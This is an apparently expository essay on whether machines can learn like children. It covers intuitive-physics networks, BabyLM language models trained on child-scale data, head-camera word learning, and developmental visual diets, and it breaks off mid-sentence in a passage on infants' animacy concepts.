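In the influential paper *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines need the equivalent of a child's "start-up software", including an intuitive grasp of the physics of objects and of other people's goals. One of their examples was Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network that learned from the screen image and the score practised for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as a professional human player, but reached less than a tenth of the human's score. Improved versions came close to the human's score but still needed hundreds of hours. People grasp the basics in a few minutes, and Lake and colleagues thought this was partly because they see floes, fish and birds as objects that behave in regular ways.

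They took no position on whether this knowledge should be programmed in or learned beforehand, so their argument is compatible with the later success of pretrained models on unfamiliar puzzles. Those models also begin a new game with a lot of earlier experience.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, built PLATO, a network that is given the objects in a video but has to learn how they behave. For every frame, PLATO receives an outline of each object and a label that tracks the object from frame to frame. One part of the model compresses each object's appearance into 16 numbers. Another part keeps a separate memory of each object, calculates how the objects affect one another, and predicts each object's numbers in the next frame.

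The researchers trained PLATO on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of things rolling, colliding, falling and going out of sight. They then tested it on five physical concepts with a machine version of violation of expectation. They made the impossible videos by cutting and rejoining possible ones, so that both kinds contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A model could tell them apart only by relating events further apart in time. PLATO's "surprise" at a video was the total error of its predictions, and it scored a point whenever the impossible videos produced more error than the matching possible ones.

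For comparison, they built a "flat" model that described the whole scene with a single list of 128 numbers, the same number PLATO used for eight objects. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Concept | PLATO | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction unless something deflects them | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects persist | 68% | 51% |
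| Solid objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

PLATO did well after only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours of viewing, scoring 75 per cent on average. It also coped with another research group's videos without further training, including a version of the drawbridge experiment with unfamiliar objects. An untrained PLATO showed no effect, so the object representations were not enough by themselves.

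The flat model performed much closer to PLATO in preliminary work where the training videos resembled the tests. This suggests that built-in objects mainly help a network apply what it has learned to new situations. But the simulator supplied the outlines and tracking labels, which solved a large part of the problem in advance. Neither a camera nor an infant's eye provides them. Piloto and colleagues noted that other methods could extract both from ordinary video. They offered PLATO as proof that visual learning can produce some physical concepts once objects are available, not as a model of how children acquire those concepts.

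### Learning objects from video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta that has no built-in concept of objects. It learns by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. An encoder turns the visible part into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises what is there, and a predictor estimates the representation of the missing part. A network that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf on a tree, whereas V-JEPA can learn representations that leave out unpredictable details.

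To measure surprise, the researchers give the trained network some frames of a video and have it predict what follows:

surprise = ‖ predictor(encoder(past frames)) − encoder(future frames) ‖

The bars stand for the distance between the predicted and actual representations, computed from the absolute differences between their numbers. Repeating this calculation along the video gives a surprise value for each moment. In a pair of one possible and one impossible video, the one with more surprise counts as the one the network classified as impossible.

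V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, two other collections. Systems that predict pixels or answer in text did little better than untrained networks. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports IntPhys scores of 59 per cent for VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor, and 56 per cent for the language-based Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with language models is loose because they produce no prediction error for video, so they had to say which of two videos was impossible.

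V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but on solidity and collisions it did not clearly beat an untrained network. Garrido and colleagues suggested that collisions and similar interactions might be too rare in the training videos, or that a system might have to handle objects to learn about them.

"Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos" concludes that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. This is a fair conclusion about machines, at least for the principles that V-JEPA learned. The network learned them without any built-in knowledge that objects exist, so a designer does not have to supply the object outlines and labels that PLATO's designers did.

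V-JEPA's success does not show whether infants learn the same principles or are born with them. Their experience also differs greatly from the network's. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video, less time than a three-month-old has been awake, still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. But the network processed those hours repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years of video. The videos were also tutorials, filmed by adults who wanted the viewer to see what was happening. Evidence about what infants inherit has to come from infants, or from animals whose early experience researchers can control. Piloto and colleagues point out that this evidence is mixed, since some animals that are mobile soon after birth seem to have basic physical concepts from the start, while visual experience can affect what human infants know.

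### Learning by acting

Piaget thought that children arrive at the idea of a lasting object by coordinating their own actions. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in images and text. They showed it pictures of towers of two to four blocks with one block out of place. In the interactive condition, the model tried 16 distances to move the block for each picture and received a reward that depended on where the block ended up and whether the tower would stand. In the other condition, the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

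With either kind of training, the model earned almost exactly the maximum reward of 20 on the task it had practised, centring the top block of a tower. Neither kind transferred reliably to new tasks. A model that had learned through interaction to centre a block on top of the tower scored −0.15 when the block was on the floor beside the tower, even though both tasks only required it to give the right sideways distance.

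Overall, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found no noticeable advantage for interactive training over supervised training, in which models learn from correct answers. Interactive training did better when models that had learned to centre the top block then had to judge whether a tower was stable. Models trained interactively scored 0.79 out of 1, and supervised models scored 0.62. Interactive training did worse when models that had learned to move a block both sideways and upwards then had to move it sideways only. Models trained interactively scored 5.4 and supervised models scored 19.3, partly because the interactive model kept giving two numbers when the new task required only one.

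The model interacted only by making a single move on a still picture and receiving a number in return, so the result doesn't rule out that months of handling objects teach a child something that watching does not. The drawbridge results do suggest that the most basic expectations come before such handling, because infants do not reach for objects in a mature way until about four months.

### A harder test and a closer look at surprise

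IntPhys 2 follows the same design as its predecessor in much more realistic scenes. Its 1,416 videos have changing light and shadow, and in many of them the camera moves, so an object can go out of view because the camera has turned away. The videos come in sets of four, in which movement alone doesn't reveal whether an event is possible. For example, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear but not if a brick blocks it, and it can bounce aside only if the brick is there.

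| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56% | 56% |
| People | | | 96% |

Bordes and colleagues reported each system's best result from several runs. Guessing would again score 50 per cent. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and later work on similar video models has not closed the gap. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of video generators and encoders to test whether it contained the information needed for the right answer. The classifiers scored 55 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and the principle.

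Researchers have also questioned whether prediction error measures surprise at a physical violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that most tests combine the error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so the error may come from something unrelated to the impossible event. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) checked this with a control much like Baillargeon's. They showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each setting the ball sometimes stopped at platform height and sometimes kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, but V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping than for falling in both settings, so the error depended on how the ball moved and not on whether the movement was possible.

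Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, compared V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden part of a scene with two versions of the scene, one with a ball in the hidden area and one without. The prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes just after a moving ball went out of sight, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The model retained a stationary ball better, but its prediction was still closer to the version with the ball in only 41 per cent of scenes on average. The infants in the 1985 drawbridge study had to keep a stationary box in mind for at least three seconds. When Xie and Alanwar hid more of the frame, as in the model's original training, this version of V-JEPA 2 retained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, so the failure depends partly on how the model is tested.

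The same model scored 84 per cent on IntPhys, which shows that a network can do well on the benchmark while losing track of hidden objects almost at once. The encoder kept the information, because a simple classifier could still read the contents of a closed box from its output, but the predictor did not use it. A short period of extra training on artificial scenes of balls in boxes largely fixed this, and the prediction then contained the ball in every test scene. The extra training also raised the model's IntPhys score to 93 per cent, but so did training without any boxes raise the score. Xie and Alanwar concluded that for these models the benchmark did not track object permanence. Their results still support the view that a network can learn permanence without built-in objects, provided its training requires it to keep track of hidden objects.

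### Conservation

Piaget also studied conservation, which children acquire much later. It is the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes, as when someone pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for conservation in 112 models that take in images and text. They gave the models video frames of someone spreading out coins, moving straws, reshaping playdough or pouring liquid, and asked whether the amount had stayed the same.

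In a standard conservation test the answer is always "the same", so a model can pass by giving that answer every time. The researchers therefore paired each of their 192 videos with another in which the amount changed. Models that did better on the standard videos tended to do worse on the ones where the amount changed. With three possible answers, random guessing would get both videos of a pair right 11 per cent of the time, and 82 of the 112 models scored below 10 per cent. Six people who took a sample of the test answered 98 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Neither showing the models more frames nor prompting them to reason about the transformation helped.

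## The amount and kind of experience children learn from

V-JEPA needed only 128 hours of video to learn some physical principles. But developers train language models on many thousands of times as many words as a child hears, and researchers often cite this gap as evidence that children learn more efficiently.

### Counting the words

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, estimates that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing roughly 10 to 30 million words, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, put the training data of many current language models at 10¹² to 10¹³ words. The smallest ratio these figures allow is

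10¹² ÷ (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 33,000,

and the largest is

10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1,000,000.

Even by maturity, an English speaker has heard fewer than 100 million words, as Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) note in *BabyBabelLM*. Such a model gets at least 10,000 times as many.

The ratio counts only words, but a child also sees and handles the things people are talking about, gets answers, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The ratio also doesn't account for repetition. A child hears each sentence once, though they may recall it later, while researchers who train networks on small datasets usually run through the data many times. The comparison is also unfair to machines because a finished language model has learned dozens of languages, several sciences and how to write programs. A network that only had to learn English grammar might need much less text.

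The BLiMP test measures a language model's grasp of grammar with 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that one of the Pythia family of small language models reached 80.5 per cent after training on the equivalent of about 230 billion words, more than 2,000 times what a person hears by the age of 13. GPT-BERT, a network designed for small datasets, reached 81 per cent with a training text of only 10 million words. Most of Pythia's training text was therefore unnecessary for this result.

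### The BabyLM challenge

GPT-BERT came out of BabyLM, an annual competition begun in 2023 that tests how well models learn from a human-sized amount of language. Entrants in the Strict-Small track may use up to 10 million words, and those in the Strict track up to 100 million. The organisers supply a collection of text, which entrants can replace with their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger collection for 2026 has 28.4 million words of transcribed speech with children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from the Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is other conversation.

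The winning entries from 2023 to 2025 mainly changed the network or its prediction task. BERT-style networks learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, while GPT-style networks learn by predicting each word from the words before it. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, was a BERT-style network in which each layer could use a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, trained one network on both tasks. The 2025 winners used the same design but hid words less often once the network could predict them easily, which concentrated training on the harder words.

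Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that ELC-BERT scored 80 per cent on BLiMP and GPT-BERT 81 per cent after training on 10 million words. After training on 100 million, GPT-BERT scored 86 per cent, the best result they found, while an ordinary GPT-2 network scored 75. Individual people agree with BLiMP's official answers about 90 per cent of the time, and the combined judgement of 20 people agrees with them 96 per cent of the time.

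GPT-BERT therefore gained only five points from ten times as much text. Bazin and colleagues found that extra text helped networks little with the constructions they handled badly at 10 million words. Some of these are central to the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little to work out grammar without inborn constraints. To turn "The boy who is laughing is tall" into a question, for example, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one gives "Is the boy who laughing is tall?" Networks trained on transcripts of speech with children tend to follow this simpler, wrong rule. On PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words and did hardly better than chance on questions.

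Even the good BLiMP scores don't show that a network can learn from what a child hears. Only about 19 per cent of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech. Two-thirds came from educational web pages and from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a much larger language model. The early competitions also allowed any number of passes through the data. Since 2025 the limit has usually amounted to ten passes, so a model in the Strict track can still process a billion words in total. Choshen and colleagues accept that children may learn from memories of what they have heard, but consider it implausible that every sentence is repeated hundreds of times.

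The 2026 edition added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. The data come from BabyBabelLM, a collection that Jumelet and colleagues assembled for 45 languages. The organisers also removed toxic material, including racist and sexualised text, from the English collection. They closed the separate tracks for learning from images and through interaction. Few people had entered them, no image-trained entry had beaten the organisers' baseline models, and no interactive entry had beaten the best text-only ones.

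### Speech to children, ordered lessons and conversation

Adults speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences about everyday things, and training neural networks on this speech has inconsistent benefits. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of speech with children as from the same amount of Wikipedia. In another, it did better with a child-oriented collection. The most favourable result is for BabyBERTa, a small network trained on five million words of speech to children. It matched RoBERTa, which was trained on 30 billion words, on Zorro, a grammar test restricted to words that occur in such speech. That restriction probably matters, since a network can't judge a sentence well if the words hardly appeared in its training data.

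Feng and Frank found that the speech a model was trained on affected its vocabulary much more than its grammar. They trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. For all 16 children, the models predicted unseen speech from their own home better than speech from the other homes, but about 95 per cent of this advantage came from words missing from a model's training data, which can include names and household terms. A simple program that counted short sequences of words showed much the same pattern. When Feng and Frank kept the number of words fixed but drew them from more children, up to 18, the models got better at predicting speech from the whole group but showed no clear change on the Zorro grammar test.

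BabyLM entrants have also tried ordering the text from easy to hard, like a school curriculum. They measured difficulty by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but none of these orders gave a consistent improvement. Letting the network's own progress determine the order has worked better. The 2025 winners did something similar when they hid fewer easy words. Parents might do this too if they adjusted what they said to what their child already knew, but Frank points out that they don't usually fine-tune their language this way.

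A transcript also removes the purpose of a conversation. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tried to restore some of it by training a model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers, in groups of three turns. The model scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, while a baseline model trained on the general BabyLM collection scored 72 per cent. But it was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one of the same length, scoring 64 per cent to the baseline's 58.

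They then gave the model feedback. In one version, they trained it directly to prefer real replies to random ones, which raised its score at recognising real replies to 68 per cent. In the other, they used reinforcement learning, with a larger language model as the standard for a good answer. They tried four rewards, based on shared words, similar meaning, a quality rating and the probability the larger model assigned to the reply. All four made the model slightly worse at recognising real replies. Neither version noticeably improved its grammar.

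This is weak evidence against the idea that children need conversation. The model received a score for each reply, whereas a child who asks for juice and gets milk learns something about what the words meant. Padovani and colleagues also did little tuning of their training settings, and BLiMP uses many words and constructions that are rare in speech to children. Their experiment does show that training a small network on dialogue, and rewarding it for plausible replies, does not by itself produce better grammar.

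Bazin and colleagues, writing in September 2026, questioned the assumptions behind the BabyLM programme. Researchers have no agreed definition of developmentally plausible data, so one winning model can train on no speech to children while other projects use nothing else. BERT-style networks score highest, but they predict missing words partly from the words that come after them, which a listener hasn't heard yet. It is also unclear whether choosing the better of two sentences requires the same ability as recognising a bad sentence on its own. Bazin and colleagues concluded that BabyLM has neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that children need inborn grammar.

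They also argued that small language models seem to learn differently from children, because childlike input should make a clear difference to the models if they learned the same way, and it did not. I find this less convincing.

Some children, such as those of the Tsimane in Bolivia, learn to speak even though people say very little directly to them. A transcript of speech also lacks the intonation, gestures and surroundings available to a child who hears it in person.

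### Learning words from a child's view

Text alone can't connect the word "ball" with a ball. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a fairly general network could learn such connections from one child's experience. The child, Sam, occasionally wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 37,486 transcribed utterances and 61 hours of the video, which is about 1 per cent of a child's waking hours over that period.

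Their network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. If "ball" often occurs when a ball is in view, the word and the object end up with similar lists. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that the network could match words to the right objects more often than not. According to Washington Square News (2024), it did best on things that appeared often, such as apples and cribs, and had trouble with knives.

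Scientific American wrote that the result suggested children may not need a special language mechanism to work out what words mean. The experiment supports this for some common nouns. But the network was given the speech as written words, so it didn't have to find where one word ended and the next began, and its command of language fell far short of a two-year-old's.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tried a similar approach on a larger scale. They used BabyView, a collection of head-camera video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, which then contained 863 hours. They first measured how closely the speech matched the picture. An existing model trained on captioned images from the web converted each utterance *i* into a list of numbers **c**ᵢ and the accompanying frame into a list **v**ᵢ. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures their similarity. The alignment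 score is

*A* = JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*),

where *P* is the distribution of cos(**c**ᵢ, **v**ᵢ) over the true pairs, and *Q* is the distribution of cos(**c**_π(i), **v**ᵢ) after a random shuffle π has reassigned the utterances. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A score near 0 therefore means that the true pairs look no better matched than random ones.

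Lin and colleagues then trained two kinds of model on each of four datasets of roughly equal size. The contrastive model learned to match pictures with text, much like Vong and colleagues' network, and the generative model learned to produce captions. The test covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, with words taken from each model's training data. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

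| Training data | Alignment score | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head-camera video (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Images with curated captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

A second model for measuring alignment gave higher scores, but the infant video still scored far lower (0.059) than the captions (0.969). The infant video's low scores make sense, because parents rarely describe what is in front of a child. They talk about lunch, or about a toy in another room.

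Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched some of the curated captions to test whether alignment caused the difference in accuracy. The contrastive model's score fell from 66.5 per cent to 64.6 when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2 when three-quarters were, and to 48.8 when all were. Alignment clearly matters, but accuracy fell surprisingly little when most of the captions were wrong. Training on the infant video produced a lower score than training on captions that were three-quarters wrong. Either far fewer than a quarter of the video's utterances describe what is in view, or other features, such as short sentences and moving, cluttered pictures, add to the difficulty.

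These results are compatible with those of Vong and colleagues, who tested a narrower skill. A network can learn what some common words refer to from one child's video without learning rarer words or grammar. The BabyView models also did slightly or moderately worse on text-only tests after training with pictures than before, which fits the failure of BabyLM's image-trained entries.

Children also influence what they see. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes the work of Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who fits toddlers and parents with head-mounted eye trackers. A toddler who picks up a toy sees it large and close, and can turn it over to see it from many sides. Yu's group found that object-recognition models trained on video from toddlers' head cameras were better than models trained on video from their parents' cameras. In another study, in which parents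 and toddlers looked at a picture book together, the toddlers' pointing reduced uncertainty about a word's meaning more than the parents' pointing did.

BabyView already contains the views that its children produced, so those views alone aren't enough for current networks. A recording preserves only the choices that suited one child at one moment. A toddler can hold up an unfamiliar object and wait for someone to name it, while a network trained on the video receives whatever comes next, whether or not it has already learned that word.

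### A better learner or better data?

One explanation for the gap is that children have a better way of learning. The strongest direct evidence comes from Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. He analysed parents' repeated reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. His model gives a child at age *t* an ability

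θ = ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*,

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, *a*₀ is a reference age and *H* is a constant number of waking hours. The odds that the child says a word of difficulty δ are e^(θ − δ), so they grow in proportion to *t*^κ. If every hour of experience counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At κ = 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2¹¹, or about 2,000.

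A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" the day after a visit to the zoo. Frank trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and found values of κ around 1, meaning that each increase in data removed a steady proportion of the networks' remaining error. For children, that proportion rose.

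This suggests that the difference lies in the learner, because the networks had text of the right kind and amount and their learning still did not speed up, but it doesn't identify what they lack. Children may accelerate because they use words they know to work out new ones, or because their memory and processing speed mature. Parents' reports of spoken words also partly reflect how well a child can pronounce them. Frank allows that richer interaction with caregivers could contribute, in which case the data would be part of the explanation.

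The argument that data are missing rests on how little of a child's life most recordings capture. BabyView's 863 hours come to about 28 hours per child. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) obtained between 6 and 27 million words for each of eight of these children and trained a separate model on each child's speech.

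Each model started with no knowledge of speech sounds or words. One part learned to divide the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. When a sequence of units became reliably predictable, the model added it to a dictionary. The models processed the days in order, and at the end of each day they replayed some speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, to imitate what memory may do during sleep. They acquired thousands of words, at rates close to the children's.

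Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, and models without the nightly replay struggled even with plenty of speech, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. The match with individual children is less impressive than it sounds, because three settings, including the amount of replay, accounted for the differences between children. Raviv and colleagues also replaced the noisy recordings with clean speech generated by computer from transcripts. Their models learned words as familiar patterns of sound, without learning what the words meant.

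Dense everyday speech and a simple learner with replay may be enough for recognising the sounds of words. For grammar, the evidence favours the explanation that children and models learn differently, since BabyLM models train on as many words as a child hears, often going through them ten times, yet still fail on questions that young children master. Conversation and shared surroundings could also explain the gap, but attempts to add them have not helped so far.

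The two explanations are hardest to separate for word meaning. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of infants in Britain and Singapore which suggests that eye contact helps them decide which words are worth learning. A network trained on video frames and transcripts gets no explicit record of such signals, and even with one it would need some way to use it. Lin and colleagues have made BabyView the fixed training set for an open competition, so any large improvement there would have to come from a better learner. No one has yet run the opposite experiment, which would give an existing learner much fuller data. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) notes that no modelling study has yet combined real sound and vision from children's lives at a realistic scale.

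## Immature senses, critical periods and the order of learning

A head-mounted camera records more than a baby can take in. A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and almost without colour. Young children can hold little in memory, and babies control few of their own movements for most of the first year. Some psychologists think these limits help because they simplify the problem a learner first faces. If so, engineers lose this benefit when they train a network on sharp images and long sentences from the start.

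### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested this idea on language. He used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Its only memory is a copy of its own internal activity from the previous word, which it receives as an extra input. The network had to predict each next word in an artificial language with singular and plural nouns, several types of verb, and relative clauses. In "The boys who the girl chases see the dog", for example, the network has to match "see" to "boys" and "chases" to "girl".

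When Elman trained the network on the full language from the beginning, it failed. He then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had only simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. After five passes through each phase's sentences, the network predicted well, even on new sentences.

But children hear complex sentences from birth, so Elman next kept the language constant and limited the network's memory. At first he wiped the copied activity after every third or fourth word. He lengthened this interval by one word per phase, and in the last phase he stopped wiping the activity. The first phase now took 12 passes instead of five, but the network eventually performed just as well.

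Elman's explanation was that a short memory filters the input. A network that can connect only three or four words learns from simple sentences and fragments of long ones. These are enough for it to learn to tell nouns from verbs, or singular from plural, and it can then use those distinctions to interpret longer sentences.

The psychologist Elissa Newport had already made a similar proposal, called "less is more", about people. She suggested that children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in only small pieces at a time, which makes it easier to find the parts that make up words and sentences. If this is right, a child might learn a complex grammar without inborn knowledge of language. But children differ from adults in many other ways that could explain their success.

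### The failure to replicate it

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) repeated the experiment with a similar network and grammar. They made some versions of the language more like English by adding restrictions based on meaning, such as allowing only dogs to bark. They trained 240 networks, half on the full language throughout and half on a sequence from simple to complex. The simple-to-complex sequence did not give better results in any of the six versions, and overall it gave worse ones.

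Rohde and Plaut argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without help, then use them to learn longer ones. A network trained at first only on simple sentences can learn a representation of them that it later has to rebuild.

Rohde and Plaut also tried settings close to Elman's, with a faster learning rate and starting weights very near zero. The networks trained on the full language again did better, with an error of 0.088 against 0.107, but both errors were far higher than the 0.0042 they got with their own settings. Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of how he set up the training, though this does not explain why his staged training worked.

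Starting small helped in only one case, which Rohde and Plaut had contrived for the purpose: every sentence contained a relative clause that gave no information about the rest of the sentence. Rohde and Plaut did not directly test a growing memory in this paper, but they thought it unlikely to help. Their longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), also contradicted Elman's finding.

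The dispute bears on how much grammar children must inherit. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who hears only correct sentences, in an almost arbitrary order, cannot learn most of the interesting classes of language. But real speech has statistical regularities, so a learner who keeps predicting a construction that never occurs gets evidence against it without being corrected. Rohde and Plaut concluded that a network can learn from such evidence without a limited memory or simplified input. The inconsistent results of easy-to-hard training in the BabyLM competition also favour their view.

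### Blurred vision and a simulated visual diet

The case for starting small is stronger in vision. When children born with cataracts have them removed later, their sharpness of vision recovers, but they have lasting difficulty with how the parts of a face fit together (O'Doherty, 2026, *Modelling Infant Development*, Stanford lecture). In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that these children miss a useful period of blur. A blurred image has little fine detail, so a learner has to combine information from a larger area, which is what recognising a face requires. Their neural network results supported this idea. Early training on blurred images led to larger receptive fields (the areas of the image to which individual units respond) and better face recognition.

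The children's difficulty is weaker evidence than the networks' results, because a child with cataracts misses much more than the normal period of blur. The benefit for networks extends beyond faces. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, a brief period of blur gave a network a lasting advantage in learning everyday categories, and the advantage continued when the network moved on to finer distinctions.

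In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated how vision develops from birth to age 25. They combined decades of measurements of human vision into three curves, for sharpness, contrast and colour, and altered each training image to match the network's simulated age. In their main version, one pass through the data corresponded to two months of life.

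For sharpness, they blurred an image *w* pixels wide by

σ = 4 × (*w*/100) × (1/30)/*x*,

where *x* is visual acuity as a fraction of the normal adult level and σ is the width of the blur in pixels. An image 100 pixels wide therefore gets a blur of 4 pixels at one-thirtieth of adult acuity and only 0.13 pixels at full acuity. For colour, they mixed a grey version of the image with the original:

image = (1 − *S*) × grey + *S* × colour,

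where *S* rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

To simulate contrast, they split each image into waves of different widths and deleted every wave weaker than a threshold

*T* = *P*β(1 − *C*)/max(*t*/λ, 1).

Here *P* is the power of the strongest wave, *C* is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and *t* is age in months. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls.

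The main test used pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 0.96 for adults and usually between 0.2 and 0.4 for neural networks. Lu and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, with different parts of the diet.

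| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (sharp colour images throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Contrast mattered most, although earlier work had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong waves in an image mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while the weak ones carry texture. Deleting the weak waves therefore forces the network to rely on shape.

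The diet also made the network more robust. At high levels of noise, blur and simulated bad weather, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network. Against one strong adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image to mislead a network, its accuracy was 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary network. The version with the strongest early restrictions also identified 36 per cent of abstract shapes hidden in scenes, while the ordinary network identified 9 per cent.

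Some of this resemblance to people comes from tuning. Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a small set of images and picked three that balanced shape bias and accuracy differently. These settings then worked on larger datasets without further adjustment. On one, the version that favoured accuracy raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and accuracy from 63 to 65 per cent. The balanced version had a higher shape bias but lost about four points of accuracy.

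To check whether the diet helped only by giving the network more varied images, Lu and colleagues also trained a network with the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the network trained in the natural order had a markedly higher shape bias. This is good evidence that order contributed, but part of the difference might arise because the natural order ends with clear images like those in the tests, while the random order includes degraded images until the end.

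### Learning what is alive before predicting what it will do

Children also learn some concepts before others. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the toys changed places, the infants expected the hand to reach for the same toy as before, but they did not expect this of an inanimate object.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, trained neural networks to predict where an actor would go. The actor moves to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. An animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, next goes to the same object as before, while an inanimate one, such as a suitcase, goes to the same place. In the first experiment, one network received a label for each actor, "animate" or "non-animate", with no indication of what the label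 meant. It reached perfect accuracy with 320 training examples. A network without the labels got about 80 per cent right with the same number of examples, and 87 per cent with four times as many.

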